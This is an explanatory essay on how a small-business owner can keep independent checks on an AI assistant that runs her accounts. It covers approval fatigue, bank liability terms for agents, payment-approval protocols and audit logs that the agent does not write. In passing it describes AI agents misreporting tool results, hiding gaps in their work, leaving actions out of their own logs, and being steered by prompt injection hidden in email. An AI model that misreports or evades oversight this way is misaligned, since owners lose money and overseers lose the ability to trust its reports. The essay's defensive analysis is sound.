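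Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 45% among the most experienced. A shop owner who can see only the assistant's summary has less chance of noticing a mistake than these radiologists, who could all see the image.

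### Approving things without reading them

The best recent evidence about AI agents comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed data from Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asked users to approve each action but also let them turn on automatic approval for everything. People who had used it fewer than 50 times used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%.

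The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the interruptions caught errors. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users may also have turned on automatic approval because they found the default annoying. The method also transfers poorly to the shop. A programmer can watch an agent work and see its code fail, but the owner got her assistant so that she wouldn't have to watch.

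Asking people to approve each step doesn't guarantee that they pay attention either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

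A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that the human testers in Anthropic's trial caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89%, and its rate stayed flat. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. Testers may also care less about a trial than about their own files, but even 17% is worryingly low.

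According to Hyrax, the same users rejected 39% of the agent's *plans*, its outlines of what it was about to do. Users may reject a plan just because they want something different, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a mistake. But they rejected only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people think harder about a few substantial decisions than about a long series of small ones. If the shop's assistant asks the owner to approve fifty payments one at a time, she may approve the forged invoice as automatically as the rest. She would probably do better to review three unusual payments carefully.

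### Does easier checking help?

In the inspection game, cheaper checks led to less cheating. Making checks easier also seems to make people more willing to do them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Earlier studies had often found that explanations didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task. In their experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, and also when a correct answer earned them more money.

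Sources can help too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a chatbot's help. Participants relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong, unless the explanation contradicted itself.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), by Yifan Ding and colleagues, found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. So a link that makes checking easier can also make it seem unnecessary.

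Easy checks can also be unreliable. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Chenglei Si and colleagues, 2024) compared people who checked claims using a model's explanations with people who read passages from a search engine. Those using explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe the explanations even when they were wrong.

These findings fit together if what matters is how easily someone can reach independent evidence. An explanation of a maze contains its own proof, because anyone can trace the path. An explanation of a bank balance doesn't. For the owner, the cheap check worth having is the bank's app on the first screen of her phone, where it takes her twenty seconds to see the balance. (How an assistant's own screens can support this is the subject of the next section.)

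### What late discovery costs

In the United States, *Regulation E* limits how much a consumer can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. The limit depends on how soon the consumer tells the bank:

| When the consumer reports | Most they can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that a card or password is lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that first shows an unauthorised transfer | $500 |
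| After those 60 days | The amounts above, plus any later transfers that a report in time would have prevented |

If the thief didn't use a card or password, for example because an account number was enough, only the 60-day deadline applies.

The two business days begin when the consumer learns of the loss, but the 60 days begin when the bank sends the statement, even if an AI files it and no human looks at it. A person who reads only the assistant's summaries could miss the 60-day deadline without knowing it existed. Ten spot checks a month would often be too slow, but reading each monthly statement when it arrives leaves plenty of time.

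Customers in the UK and the EU have longer, up to 13 months, but they must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay once they know about it. If a card is lost or stolen, they generally pay at most £35 of the loss in the UK and €50 in the EU, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank could argue that giving a password to an AI was grossly negligent.

None of the American limits applies to the shop, because Regulation E covers only consumer accounts. Under state commercial law, a business can bear the whole loss if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. The bank generally has only two banking days to return an unauthorised electronic debit from a business account through the main US network, compared with 60 days for a consumer account. The shop owner therefore has good reason to check her business account every working day, whatever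 the square-root formula gives.

### Banks' new terms for AI agents

Regulation E has another gap. If a customer gives someone access to an account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. A speaker quoted by Backbase, a banking software company, gives the example of lending a friend a card to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla instead, the bank doesn't have to refund it.

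Neither regulators nor courts have ruled on whether an AI agent counts as such a friend, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*, a report for the Swedish business site Realtid. Several large American banks have taken a position on the question in their terms.

Wells Fargo's new section on AI agents took effect on 24 November 2026. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its central provision, that an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank doesn't monitor what agents do, and the customer is responsible even if an agent exceeds its instructions or acts on manipulated information, as in a prompt injection attack. Customers who withdraw an agent's permission remain responsible until they notify the bank, and they must keep evidence of the withdrawal and show it to the bank on request.

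Colliander describes similar changes at other banks. JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October so that customers who give an outside AI access to their accounts accept all the losses. In mid-November, Citi made customers responsible even if the AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked, though its new terms don't apply to the bank's own AI agents. PNC changed its terms the same week as Citi, and Citizens sent its customers a similar notice.

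These terms may not be enforceable in every case. Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's apply only as far as the law allows, and PYMNTS reports in *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) that regulators are examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents are unfair. A consultant quoted by Colliander asks what happens if a customer can prove that she told an agent to stop and it carried on anyway, and nobody seems to have an answer yet.

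The principle is older than the AI section. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's agreement already treated everything a human delegate did as authorised, including transactions the customer didn't want, and made the customer responsible for supervising the delegate. Under the same agreement, a rule that cheques need two signatures doesn't apply to electronic transfers, so one authorised person can send money alone even if the customer relies on two-person control.

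This makes it more important for the shop owner to notice an unwanted payment early, since she may have no claim to a refund. If she stops using the assistant, she should remove its access in the bank's own settings, tell the bank herself, and keep the confirmation on paper or somewhere else the assistant can't reach. If she instead asks the assistant to cancel its own access and it falsely reports that it has, she could remain liable for what it does next.

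Some banks still offer a safer arrangement. Citi bars outside agents from logging in but lets customers share limited, read-only data through certain providers, as Albu reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

### When the AI reads what a person can't see

So far the owner could always open the bank's app and read it. Many people who would benefit most from an AI assistant can't do this easily.

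Blind people have faced this problem for years, because they use AI to describe photographs, labels and documents. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) found that blind people placed a lot of trust in the captions. When a caption didn't fit its post, they often imagined details that would reconcile the two instead of suspecting the caption was wrong.

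Later research found more active checking. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they verify AI output. Participants experimented with the tools to learn where they failed, used non-visual skills such as touch, compared answers from several devices, and chose carefully when to ask sighted people. The interviews show which methods people use but not how many errors those methods catch.

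Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested one of these methods in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. They presented 15 blind and low-vision people with the differences between several AI-generated descriptions of the same image. Participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description. The improvement is large, but the study was small, and the method depends on the descriptions disagreeing. It can't reveal an error that every model makes, such as misreading a smudged digit in the same way.

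A blind shop owner often has a better way to check her bank balance than asking an AI to interpret a picture of it. If the bank has built its app properly, a *screen reader*, which is software that speaks the text in an app, can read her the bank's own figure of $12,200. She could also ring the bank's automated balance line or ask for statements in Braille. She needs an AI description only when the information exists solely as an image, such as a photographed invoice. If the invoice is large, she could ask the supplier to read out the amount.

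### When a person can't read the language

Someone who can't read English can compare the digits on an English bank statement with the digits in the assistant's report. Letters and contracts are harder to check this way. Asking the assistant to translate its translation back is an in-band check, though it can expose honest mistakes. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru and colleagues had doctors decide whether to give patients machine-translated discharge instructions. Translating the text back into English helped the doctors find harmful errors that an automatic quality score often missed.

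Back-translation wouldn't reveal a paragraph the assistant had left out on purpose, because the assistant could put it back when translating in the other direction. For an important letter, the owner can give the original to a different translator who hasn't seen the assistant's version. She can also ring the sender on a number already on file and ask for an interpreter.

### When a person needs someone else to check

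A person with dementia or another cognitive impairment may be able to open the bank's app but unable to notice that a figure is wrong or remember what it was last week. Another person has to do the independent check for them.

Some banks let a customer give a relative view-only access. At Wells Fargo, a guest user needs their own username and password, and can see balances and transactions but can't move money. The relative can then see the bank's record without going through the AI or borrowing the customer's password, which would also let them make payments.

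A *trusted contact* has less access. American brokerages must make a reasonable effort to get the name of one for each individual customer's account. If the firm suspects fraud or can't reach the customer, it can call this person. The role doesn't include the right to see the account or trade in it. This protects privacy, but it means the contact learns of a problem only if the firm notices it first.

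Either arrangement can go wrong, because the helper may steal, and a trusted person can do a great deal of damage. In 2019, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied banks' reports of suspected financial exploitation of older people. The average loss was about $50,000 when the victim knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. These figures cover only cases that banks noticed and reported, so they don't show how often relatives steal.

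View-only access limits the risk, since a relative who can't move money can't steal it directly. But the relative can still use what they see to pressure the account holder for a gift or a loan, or to control the account holder by monitoring every purchase. The account holder should be able to end the access without asking the relative.

Splitting the work between people reduces the risk further. If a daughter helps with payments, a son or an accountant can have the view-only login. The AI assistant can also be a check on the daughter by pointing out unusual withdrawals to the account holder, but only if the daughter doesn't control the assistant too. A relative who sets up the AI, holds its password and is the only other person who sees the bank account controls every channel, much as Wasendorf did at Peregrine.

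## How should an assistant be built so that independent checks survive?

An assistant with too many permissions can defeat every check, as can a relative who controls every channel. The most dependable protection is to limit what the assistant can access, because this works whether the assistant is mistaken, deceived or dishonest. Honest reporting also helps, but only if the assistant behaves well.

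### Which powers to withhold

The shop's assistant needs to read transactions and mail, keep the ledger and prepare payments. For none of this does it need any of the following powers:

| Power to withhold | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Changing the phone number or address the bank has on file | The bank's warnings go to someone else |
| Turning off alerts or paper statements | The owner mistakes the silence for a quiet month |
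| Deleting or hiding the bank's messages | A warning arrives but she never sees it |
| Releasing payments or adding payees | The assistant approves its own mistakes |
| Changing its own permissions | It gains any of the other powers |
| Operating her phone | It can reach the bank's app and its approval screen |

The bank and the mail service have to enforce the limits on what the assistant can do, because the assistant could misread an instruction such as "never delete messages from the bank", or an attacker could override it with text hidden in an email. If the mail service can't let an assistant read messages without also letting it delete them, the owner can have the bank send its notices to her phone instead.

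Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for company agents in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*. They want limits kept where the agent can't read or change them, and enforced by fixed rules instead of an AI's judgement. If an agent may make ten trades an hour, for example, a gateway between the agent and the market counts the trades and blocks the eleventh. Redpanda, which employs Akidau, Rockwood and their colleagues, sells a system of this kind.

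In Akidau and colleagues' demonstration, AI agents manage several clients' investments. The gateway attaches the client's identity to each request, so an agent can't ask for another client's account. Orders above a set value wait for a person's approval. Akidau and colleagues write that an agent can't avoid this by misreporting an order's value, but the system appears to compare the threshold with the agent's own estimate. If so, an agent that valued a $50,000 order at $500 might get it through without approval. To prevent this, the shop owner's bank should apply her limits to the payment it holds, not to the assistant's description of it.

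The design also assumes that the platform's operators are trustworthy and have set the right limits. Akidau and colleagues showed that the system runs but didn't measure how many errors it prevents.

### Notices that bypass the assistant

The bank should notify the owner directly, on a phone the assistant can't operate, when

- someone adds a payee or changes a payee's account details,
- a payment above an amount she has chosen is waiting to leave,
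- a payment fails or comes back,
- a new login appears or an existing one gains permissions, or
- someone changes her contact details, alerts or statement delivery.

When someone changes the contact details on an account, the bank should write to the old address as well as the new one. Otherwise, the only notice goes to whoever made the change.

Because alerts can stop without her noticing, the bank should also send her a short message with the balance every Monday, even when nothing has happened. If the message doesn't come, she knows to open the bank's app.

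She also needs a list of everything that can access her account. The EU's new payment rules will require banks to give customers dashboards where they can monitor and withdraw the data access they have granted, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. The Council, which represents EU governments, adopted its position on the rules by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman (2026), *Two EU sites, two clocks*. The dashboards cover services that connect through the bank's official interface. They might not show an AI agent that logs in with the customer's own password, because the bank can mistake it for the customer.

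For the shop, the arrangement could look like this:

| Job | Assistant | Owner | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Reads and reports it | Checks it in the app | Texts it every Monday |
| Payment to a known supplier | Prepares it | Releases it on her phone | Refuses a release from the assistant's login |
| New account details | Finds the invoice and the old details | Rings the supplier, then approves the payee | Shows her the full account number |
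| Monthly statement | Matches the entries | Compares the closing balance and reads the outstanding items | Posts a paper copy |
| Alerts and contact details | No access | Changes them herself | Notifies the old and new contacts |

The assistant still does most of the work. The owner's part might take a few minutes a day, plus an occasional phone call.

### Approval outside the conversation

When the assistant needs the owner's approval to pay a supplier $6,200, it's safer if the bank sends the request to a separate device, shows the amount and payee from its own records, and accepts her approval for that payment only. If the assistant asked in its chat window instead, she would see only what it wrote, and nothing would tie her "yes" to the payment it then submitted.

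#### Dynamic linking

EU law already requires much of this for payments. When a payment needs strong authentication, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the bank to tell the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate an authentication code specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The regulation calls this *dynamic linking*. The UK has the same rule, in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

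One way to make such a code is

code = f(k, amount, payee, n)

where

- k is a secret key,
- n is a number used only once, and
- f is a function whose result nobody can predict without knowing k.

Suppose the owner approves $6,200 to her supplier, and malicious software then replaces the supplier's account number with a thief's. The bank calculates the code for the payment it received, gets a different result, and rejects the payment. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, points out that the rules don't specify a technical solution, so banks can use other designs. The code doesn't have to come from the payer's device.

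The rule lets banks skip strong authentication for payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted, for some remote payments of up to €30, and for payments they judge to be low-risk. Adding a payee to the trusted list does require strong authentication, and the owner should do this herself, because later payments to that payee may not need her approval.

When a customer approves a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to match the total and the payees, but it doesn't mention the amount for each payee. If the owner approves $6,200 for one supplier and $400 for another, swapping the two amounts would leave the total and the payees unchanged. A careful bank would tie the code to each amount anyway. If her bank doesn't, she should approve large payments one at a time.

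Even without these gaps, dynamic linking can't show that the shop owes the money or that the account belongs to the supplier. If the assistant copied the thief's account number from the forged email, the bank would display that number accurately, and a valid code would confirm that the owner had approved it.

#### CIBA

Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out a standard way for software to request approval on another device. It's known as CIBA. If the shop's bank used it with the assistant, it would work like this:

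1. The assistant sends the bank a request that identifies the owner and states what access it wants.
2. The bank gives the assistant a reference number and contacts the owner's phone.
3. She proves her identity on the phone and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the bank gives the assistant a *token*, a digital pass for the access she granted.

The assistant never handles her password. But CIBA doesn't require her phone to show an amount or a payee. The request can include a short *binding message*, which appears on both devices so she can tell that both are showing the same request. This message is optional, and the software making the request supplies it, so an assistant could write "Pay supplier $6,200" while requesting much broader access.

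ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, makes the message mandatory in its version of CIBA, so the person always sees a stated purpose, but the requester still supplies it. A bank that uses CIBA for payments should instead have the approval screen show details taken directly from the payment it is about to make.

CIBA also allows for a secret code that the requesting software must send with each request, so that strangers can't flood someone's phone with approval requests. This code wouldn't restrain an assistant that already has it.

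#### Payment protocols for agents

Newer protocols, such as Google's *AP2*, are designed for AI agents that shop. AP2 is meant to establish whether the user authorised a particular purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets login standards, is developing specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

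AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The agent may choose the goods, but the user approves them on a *Trusted Surface*, a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. When the user is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares two *mandates*, one giving permission to buy these items and the other to pay for them. Both contain a *hash* of the merchant's record, which is a digital fingerprint that changes if the record does.
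3. The user sees the purchase on the Trusted Surface and approves it.
4. The merchant checks the mandate to buy, and the company that provides the payment credentials checks the mandate to pay.

When the user won't be present, she approves limits in advance. The agent later signs the purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check that it falls within her limits.

Under AP2, the agent drafts the mandates according to its own understanding of what the user wants, and the specification doesn't cover how it reaches that understanding. If the shop owner asks for 100 paper bags and the agent drafts a limit of 1,000, an order for 1,000 will pass every later check unless she notices the mistake on the Trusted Surface. The agent also isn't supposed to reuse her limits for another purchase unless the first was rejected. Because this rule relies on the agent to follow it, the merchant or the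 payment company also needs to keep count of the purchases.

The receipts go to the agent and the payment companies, and AP2 doesn't require anyone to send them to the user. Unless her bank notifies her, she may hear about the outcome only from the agent. One company may also fill every role in the protocol, including the agent and the Trusted Surface, and the user then depends on how well the company keeps those roles separate.

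Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, has published a draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the customer authorised the agent to do.

| Method | What a valid approval shows | What it leaves open |
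|---|---|---|
| Dynamic linking | The payer approved this amount for this payee | Whether the payee is the right one and the money is owed |
| CIBA | The user approved a request on her own device | Whether the message described the request correctly |
| AP2, user present | The user approved these items at this price | Whether the agent's reasons for choosing them were sound |
| AP2, user absent | The purchase falls within limits the user approved | Whether the limits match what she asked for |

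These methods ensure that the payment sent is the one the owner approved. They don't replace the call to the supplier, because she could still approve a payment based on a forged email.

### Records the agent does not write

The owner may later want to know what the assistant did unsupervised. If the only record is the assistant's own log, she still has to trust the assistant. Akidau and colleagues have the platform record every request that passes through it, from an agent's first search to the final trade, so that the agent can't leave out a step.

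Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examines which records are needed to settle a claim about an agent. Zhao calls a claim *auditable* if it specifies four things in advance:

- the policy that the agent was supposed to follow, and which version,
- the actions and the period that the claim covers,
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each one, and
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

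The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before anyone checks any records. A claim that passes can still be judged *supported*, *contradicted* or *undecidable*.

Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. Zhao first narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March. A person must have approved the recipient and the attachment before each email was sent. The case has three records: the agent's log, the approval server's log, and the log of the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

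| Email | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| To an approved recipient | All three records match, and the approval came first | This email followed the policy |
| To a press address | The gateway delivered it after someone confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | The March claim is contradicted |
| With a missing reference | The agent's log names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
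| Not in the agent's log | The agent's signed log has three emails, but the gateway has four | Undecidable until someone finds out who sent the fourth |

In the third case, an auditor who reported a violation might be wrong, because the approval could have been in the lost log. The auditor should report the case as undecidable and name the missing record, so the firm knows what to keep next time.

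A single violation can contradict the claim for the whole month, but supporting the claim requires a record that would have revealed any violation. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The agent's log is identical in both, so someone who reads only that log can't tell whether the claim is true.

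A signed log can be genuine but incomplete. The signature shows who wrote the entries. In a *hash chain*, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so later changes can be detected if an outsider has kept one of the fingerprints. Neither the signature nor the chain can reveal an action that the agent never logged. Zhao cites a 2026 experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

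Zhao hasn't tested the auditing method on a real agent. The proofs assume that the independent records are accurate and that the agent can't alter them, a condition Wasendorf broke at Peregrine.

The shop owner can still use the idea. "Nothing needs your attention" isn't auditable, because it doesn't specify what would count as needing attention. "I paid every supplier invoice due in October" is much better, because she can compare it with the bank's list of payments and the monthly statements that many suppliers send. If a supplier still lists an October invoice as unpaid, she has a reason to doubt the claim, though the payment may have crossed with the statement in the post. If a supplier sends no statement, she should treat its invoices as unchecked, not as paid.

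#### A verifier that reads the screen

When no outside log exists, a separate program can look at the result. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built TaskVM, a system in which one AI operates applications while another checks fresh screenshots. Before the work starts, the user specifies what should change and what must stay the same. In one example, a meeting has to move by a day but a flight booking must not. The verifier accepts the task only if

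(observed state matches desired state) and (protected facts are unchanged)

It doesn't see the first AI's reasoning, and a report that the task is finished doesn't count as evidence.

In a test with 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 (58%). The same model working directly, without TaskVM, did so in 18 (50%), or in 17 (47%) when it made a plan first. A difference of three or four tasks could easily be due to chance. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the model working directly.

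Every AI role in the test used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the verifier may misread a screen in the same way as the AI it is checking. The verifier also can't detect a false page, such as one that shows a successful return the website never saved, unless it looks up the order again.

In a separate study with 37 people, Yang and colleagues made the results identical in TaskVM and a chat interface, but participants still trusted TaskVM more. A visible checker may therefore reassure people more than it protects them.

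### How the assistant should report

Access limits don't tell the owner which of the report's figures to check. The report itself can make this much easier. A better Friday report might have these lines:

| Vague line | Better line |
|---|---|
| "Balance: $18,400." | "Balance: $18,400, from the bank connection on Wednesday at 6:10 p.m. I could not connect on Thursday or today." |
| "Supplier invoice paid." | "I submitted $6,200 on Wednesday and the bank accepted the request. I have not seen the money leave the account. The account number is new." |
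| "No messages need your attention." | "I read 60 of 90 messages. Nothing in those 60 seemed urgent." |
| "All figures verified." | "To check without me, open the bank's app on your phone, and ring the supplier on the number from an old invoice." |

An assistant's summary is better when it gives the source and time of each figure, so the owner can see when a balance is out of date. It is also better when it separates what the assistant saw from what it inferred. For example, an accepted payment request suggests that the supplier will get the money but doesn't prove it. If thirty messages are unread, the summary should include that so the owner knows where to look.

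The assistant should never discourage a user from checking, for example by telling her that she doesn't need to open her bank's app. If she finds a different balance there, the assistant should show her both figures and suggest that she ask the bank, instead of explaining the difference away.

The assistant should also say when it has deliberately decided not to act. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, has agents record abstentions so that "I should not decide this" isn't mistaken for a failure or a timeout. For the shop, "I left this invoice for you because the account is new" is more useful than a report that omits the invoice.

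Developers' published guidelines ask for some of this. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, treats deliberately withholding important information as misleading users, and asks the assistant to tell users about actions they would want to know about. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made.

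These documents describe what the developers want, which isn't always what the models do. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on testing the model, describes cases in which the model misreported what a tool had returned. An assistant with this fault could receive a figure of $12,200 from the bank and still report the $18,400 it expected.

Instructions alone are also a weak remedy. In OverclaimBench, most of the agents that left gaps in their reviews didn't disclose them, even though they were prompted to explain how they had scoped the work. So ordinary software should fill in the facts it can measure. The program that connects to the bank can put the balance and the time directly into the report, and the mail program can count the messages the assistant opened. The model can write the commentary but can't alter those fields. This would catch many honest errors,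 but the report would still come through the assistant's own app, so the owner would still need the bank's own app to check it independently.

### A trial of consumer assistants

In September 2026, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues measured what happens when an assistant has to stop and ask before it acts (*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*). They tested an assistant called Fo in a simulated world of businesses and people. They work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, and they also designed the tasks and the grading.

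Some tasks were traps for the assistants. For example, a user might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft without having approved sending it, or tell the assistant something private that didn't belong in a group email. An assistant kept the user's trust if it did nothing the user hadn't agreed to. In matching control tasks, the user did want the action, so an assistant couldn't score well by refusing everything.

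For comparison, they gave three ordinary AI models the same tools and a one-sentence instruction to act for the user:

| Measure | Fo | Three base models |
|---|---|---|
| Trap runs in which the assistant kept the user's trust | 94% | 59% to 75% |
| Legitimate actions that went ahead | 91% | 94% to 95% |
| Errands completed | 71% | 50% to 64% |
| User replies per run, trust tasks | 0.82 | 0.23 to 0.50 |
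| User replies per run, control tasks | 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.19 |

Fo violated the user's trust much less often, but it needed more replies from the user and let slightly fewer legitimate actions through. Some of the extra replies were to questions with an obvious answer, because the user in the control tasks always says yes. The number of replies is only a rough measure of how often an assistant asks, since the simulated user also replied to reports.

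Fo's guardrails hold a message before it goes out and let the user stop it. With the guardrails on, the assistant still tried to send much the same unrequested emails as with them off, but the emails didn't go out. This supports putting limits outside the model. However, Fo still kept the user's trust in 88% of trap runs with the guardrails off, so most of its lead came from other things Fo adds to the model, such as instructions.

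The guardrails also made mistakes. In most of the messages it changed, the privacy guardrail removed a detail the user had asked to share, such as travel dates. This didn't change any graded result, but some recipients didn't get information they needed.

An assistant that performs well on its maker's tasks may do worse elsewhere. Olieslagers and colleagues didn't test real businesses or measure how well their AI grader agreed with people. The AI playing the user made the wrong decision 11% of the time, and the researchers excluded 32 runs in which this error changed a grade. The traps mainly involved unwanted messages and private details, so the trial is better evidence about unauthorised actions than about false reports.

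### Objections and replies

#### Too much friction

People use an assistant to save time, and every alert and approval uses up some of the time saved. Too many approvals also cause the approval fatigue described earlier. The trial shows that even a good system interrupts people unnecessarily.

The best reply is to ask the owner for fewer, more substantial decisions. The owner can release small payments to known suppliers together once a week and review new payees and large invoices separately. Zhao similarly prefers one approval for a defined batch of actions to a confirmation for each. The owner can still check a batch as long as the approval lists exactly what it covers. The owner can also look at a balance in the bank's app without delaying the assistant.

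Independent checks will still cause some inconvenience. A supplier may wait a day for payment because the owner didn't see the request, and the owner may reasonably decide that the check isn't worth the delay for a $40 order.

#### Less privacy

An independent log creates another copy of sensitive information that a thief could steal. A company that records everything the assistant reads would have the shop's mail, accounts and customer details.

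Zhao proposes keeping only the fields needed to settle the claim, and limiting who can see them and for how long. To check the March emails, the gateway needs the time, the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment, but not the attachment itself. However, a fingerprint of something short, such as a phone number, can reveal the original, because someone can compute the fingerprints of all possible numbers and look for a match. AP2 guards against a related attack by requiring merchants to sign with a method that adds randomness.

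Notices from the bank are less of a problem, because the bank already has the information. Other people may be able to read them on a locked phone, but the owner can hide the details until she unlocks it.

#### People will switch the checks off

Many experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent turned on automatic approval, and shop owners may do the same. People are entitled to take risks with their own money, and if software blocks them, they may switch to a less careful competitor.

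Designers can let a user raise her approval limit without letting the assistant raise it for her. She should be able to make the change only in the bank's own app, and the bank could wait a day before applying it and send a notice to her phone. The assistant then can't remove the limit itself, even if a thief tricks it into trying. The delay also gives her time to reconsider if the assistant, or someone posing as the bank, talked her into the change.

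No design can stop an owner from giving the assistant her phone and passcode, and the companies involved may not try very hard to discourage it. An assistant's maker wants a smooth product, and a bank whose terms put the losses on the customer has less reason to insist on checks. Olieslagers and colleagues argue that the company running an agent has a particular responsibility because only it can see failures across all its users. But that company would be checking its own product, so switching off approvals shouldn't also switch off the bank's notices. The owner would then learn of a bad payment only after it had gone out, but she could learn of it from the bank instead of the assistant.
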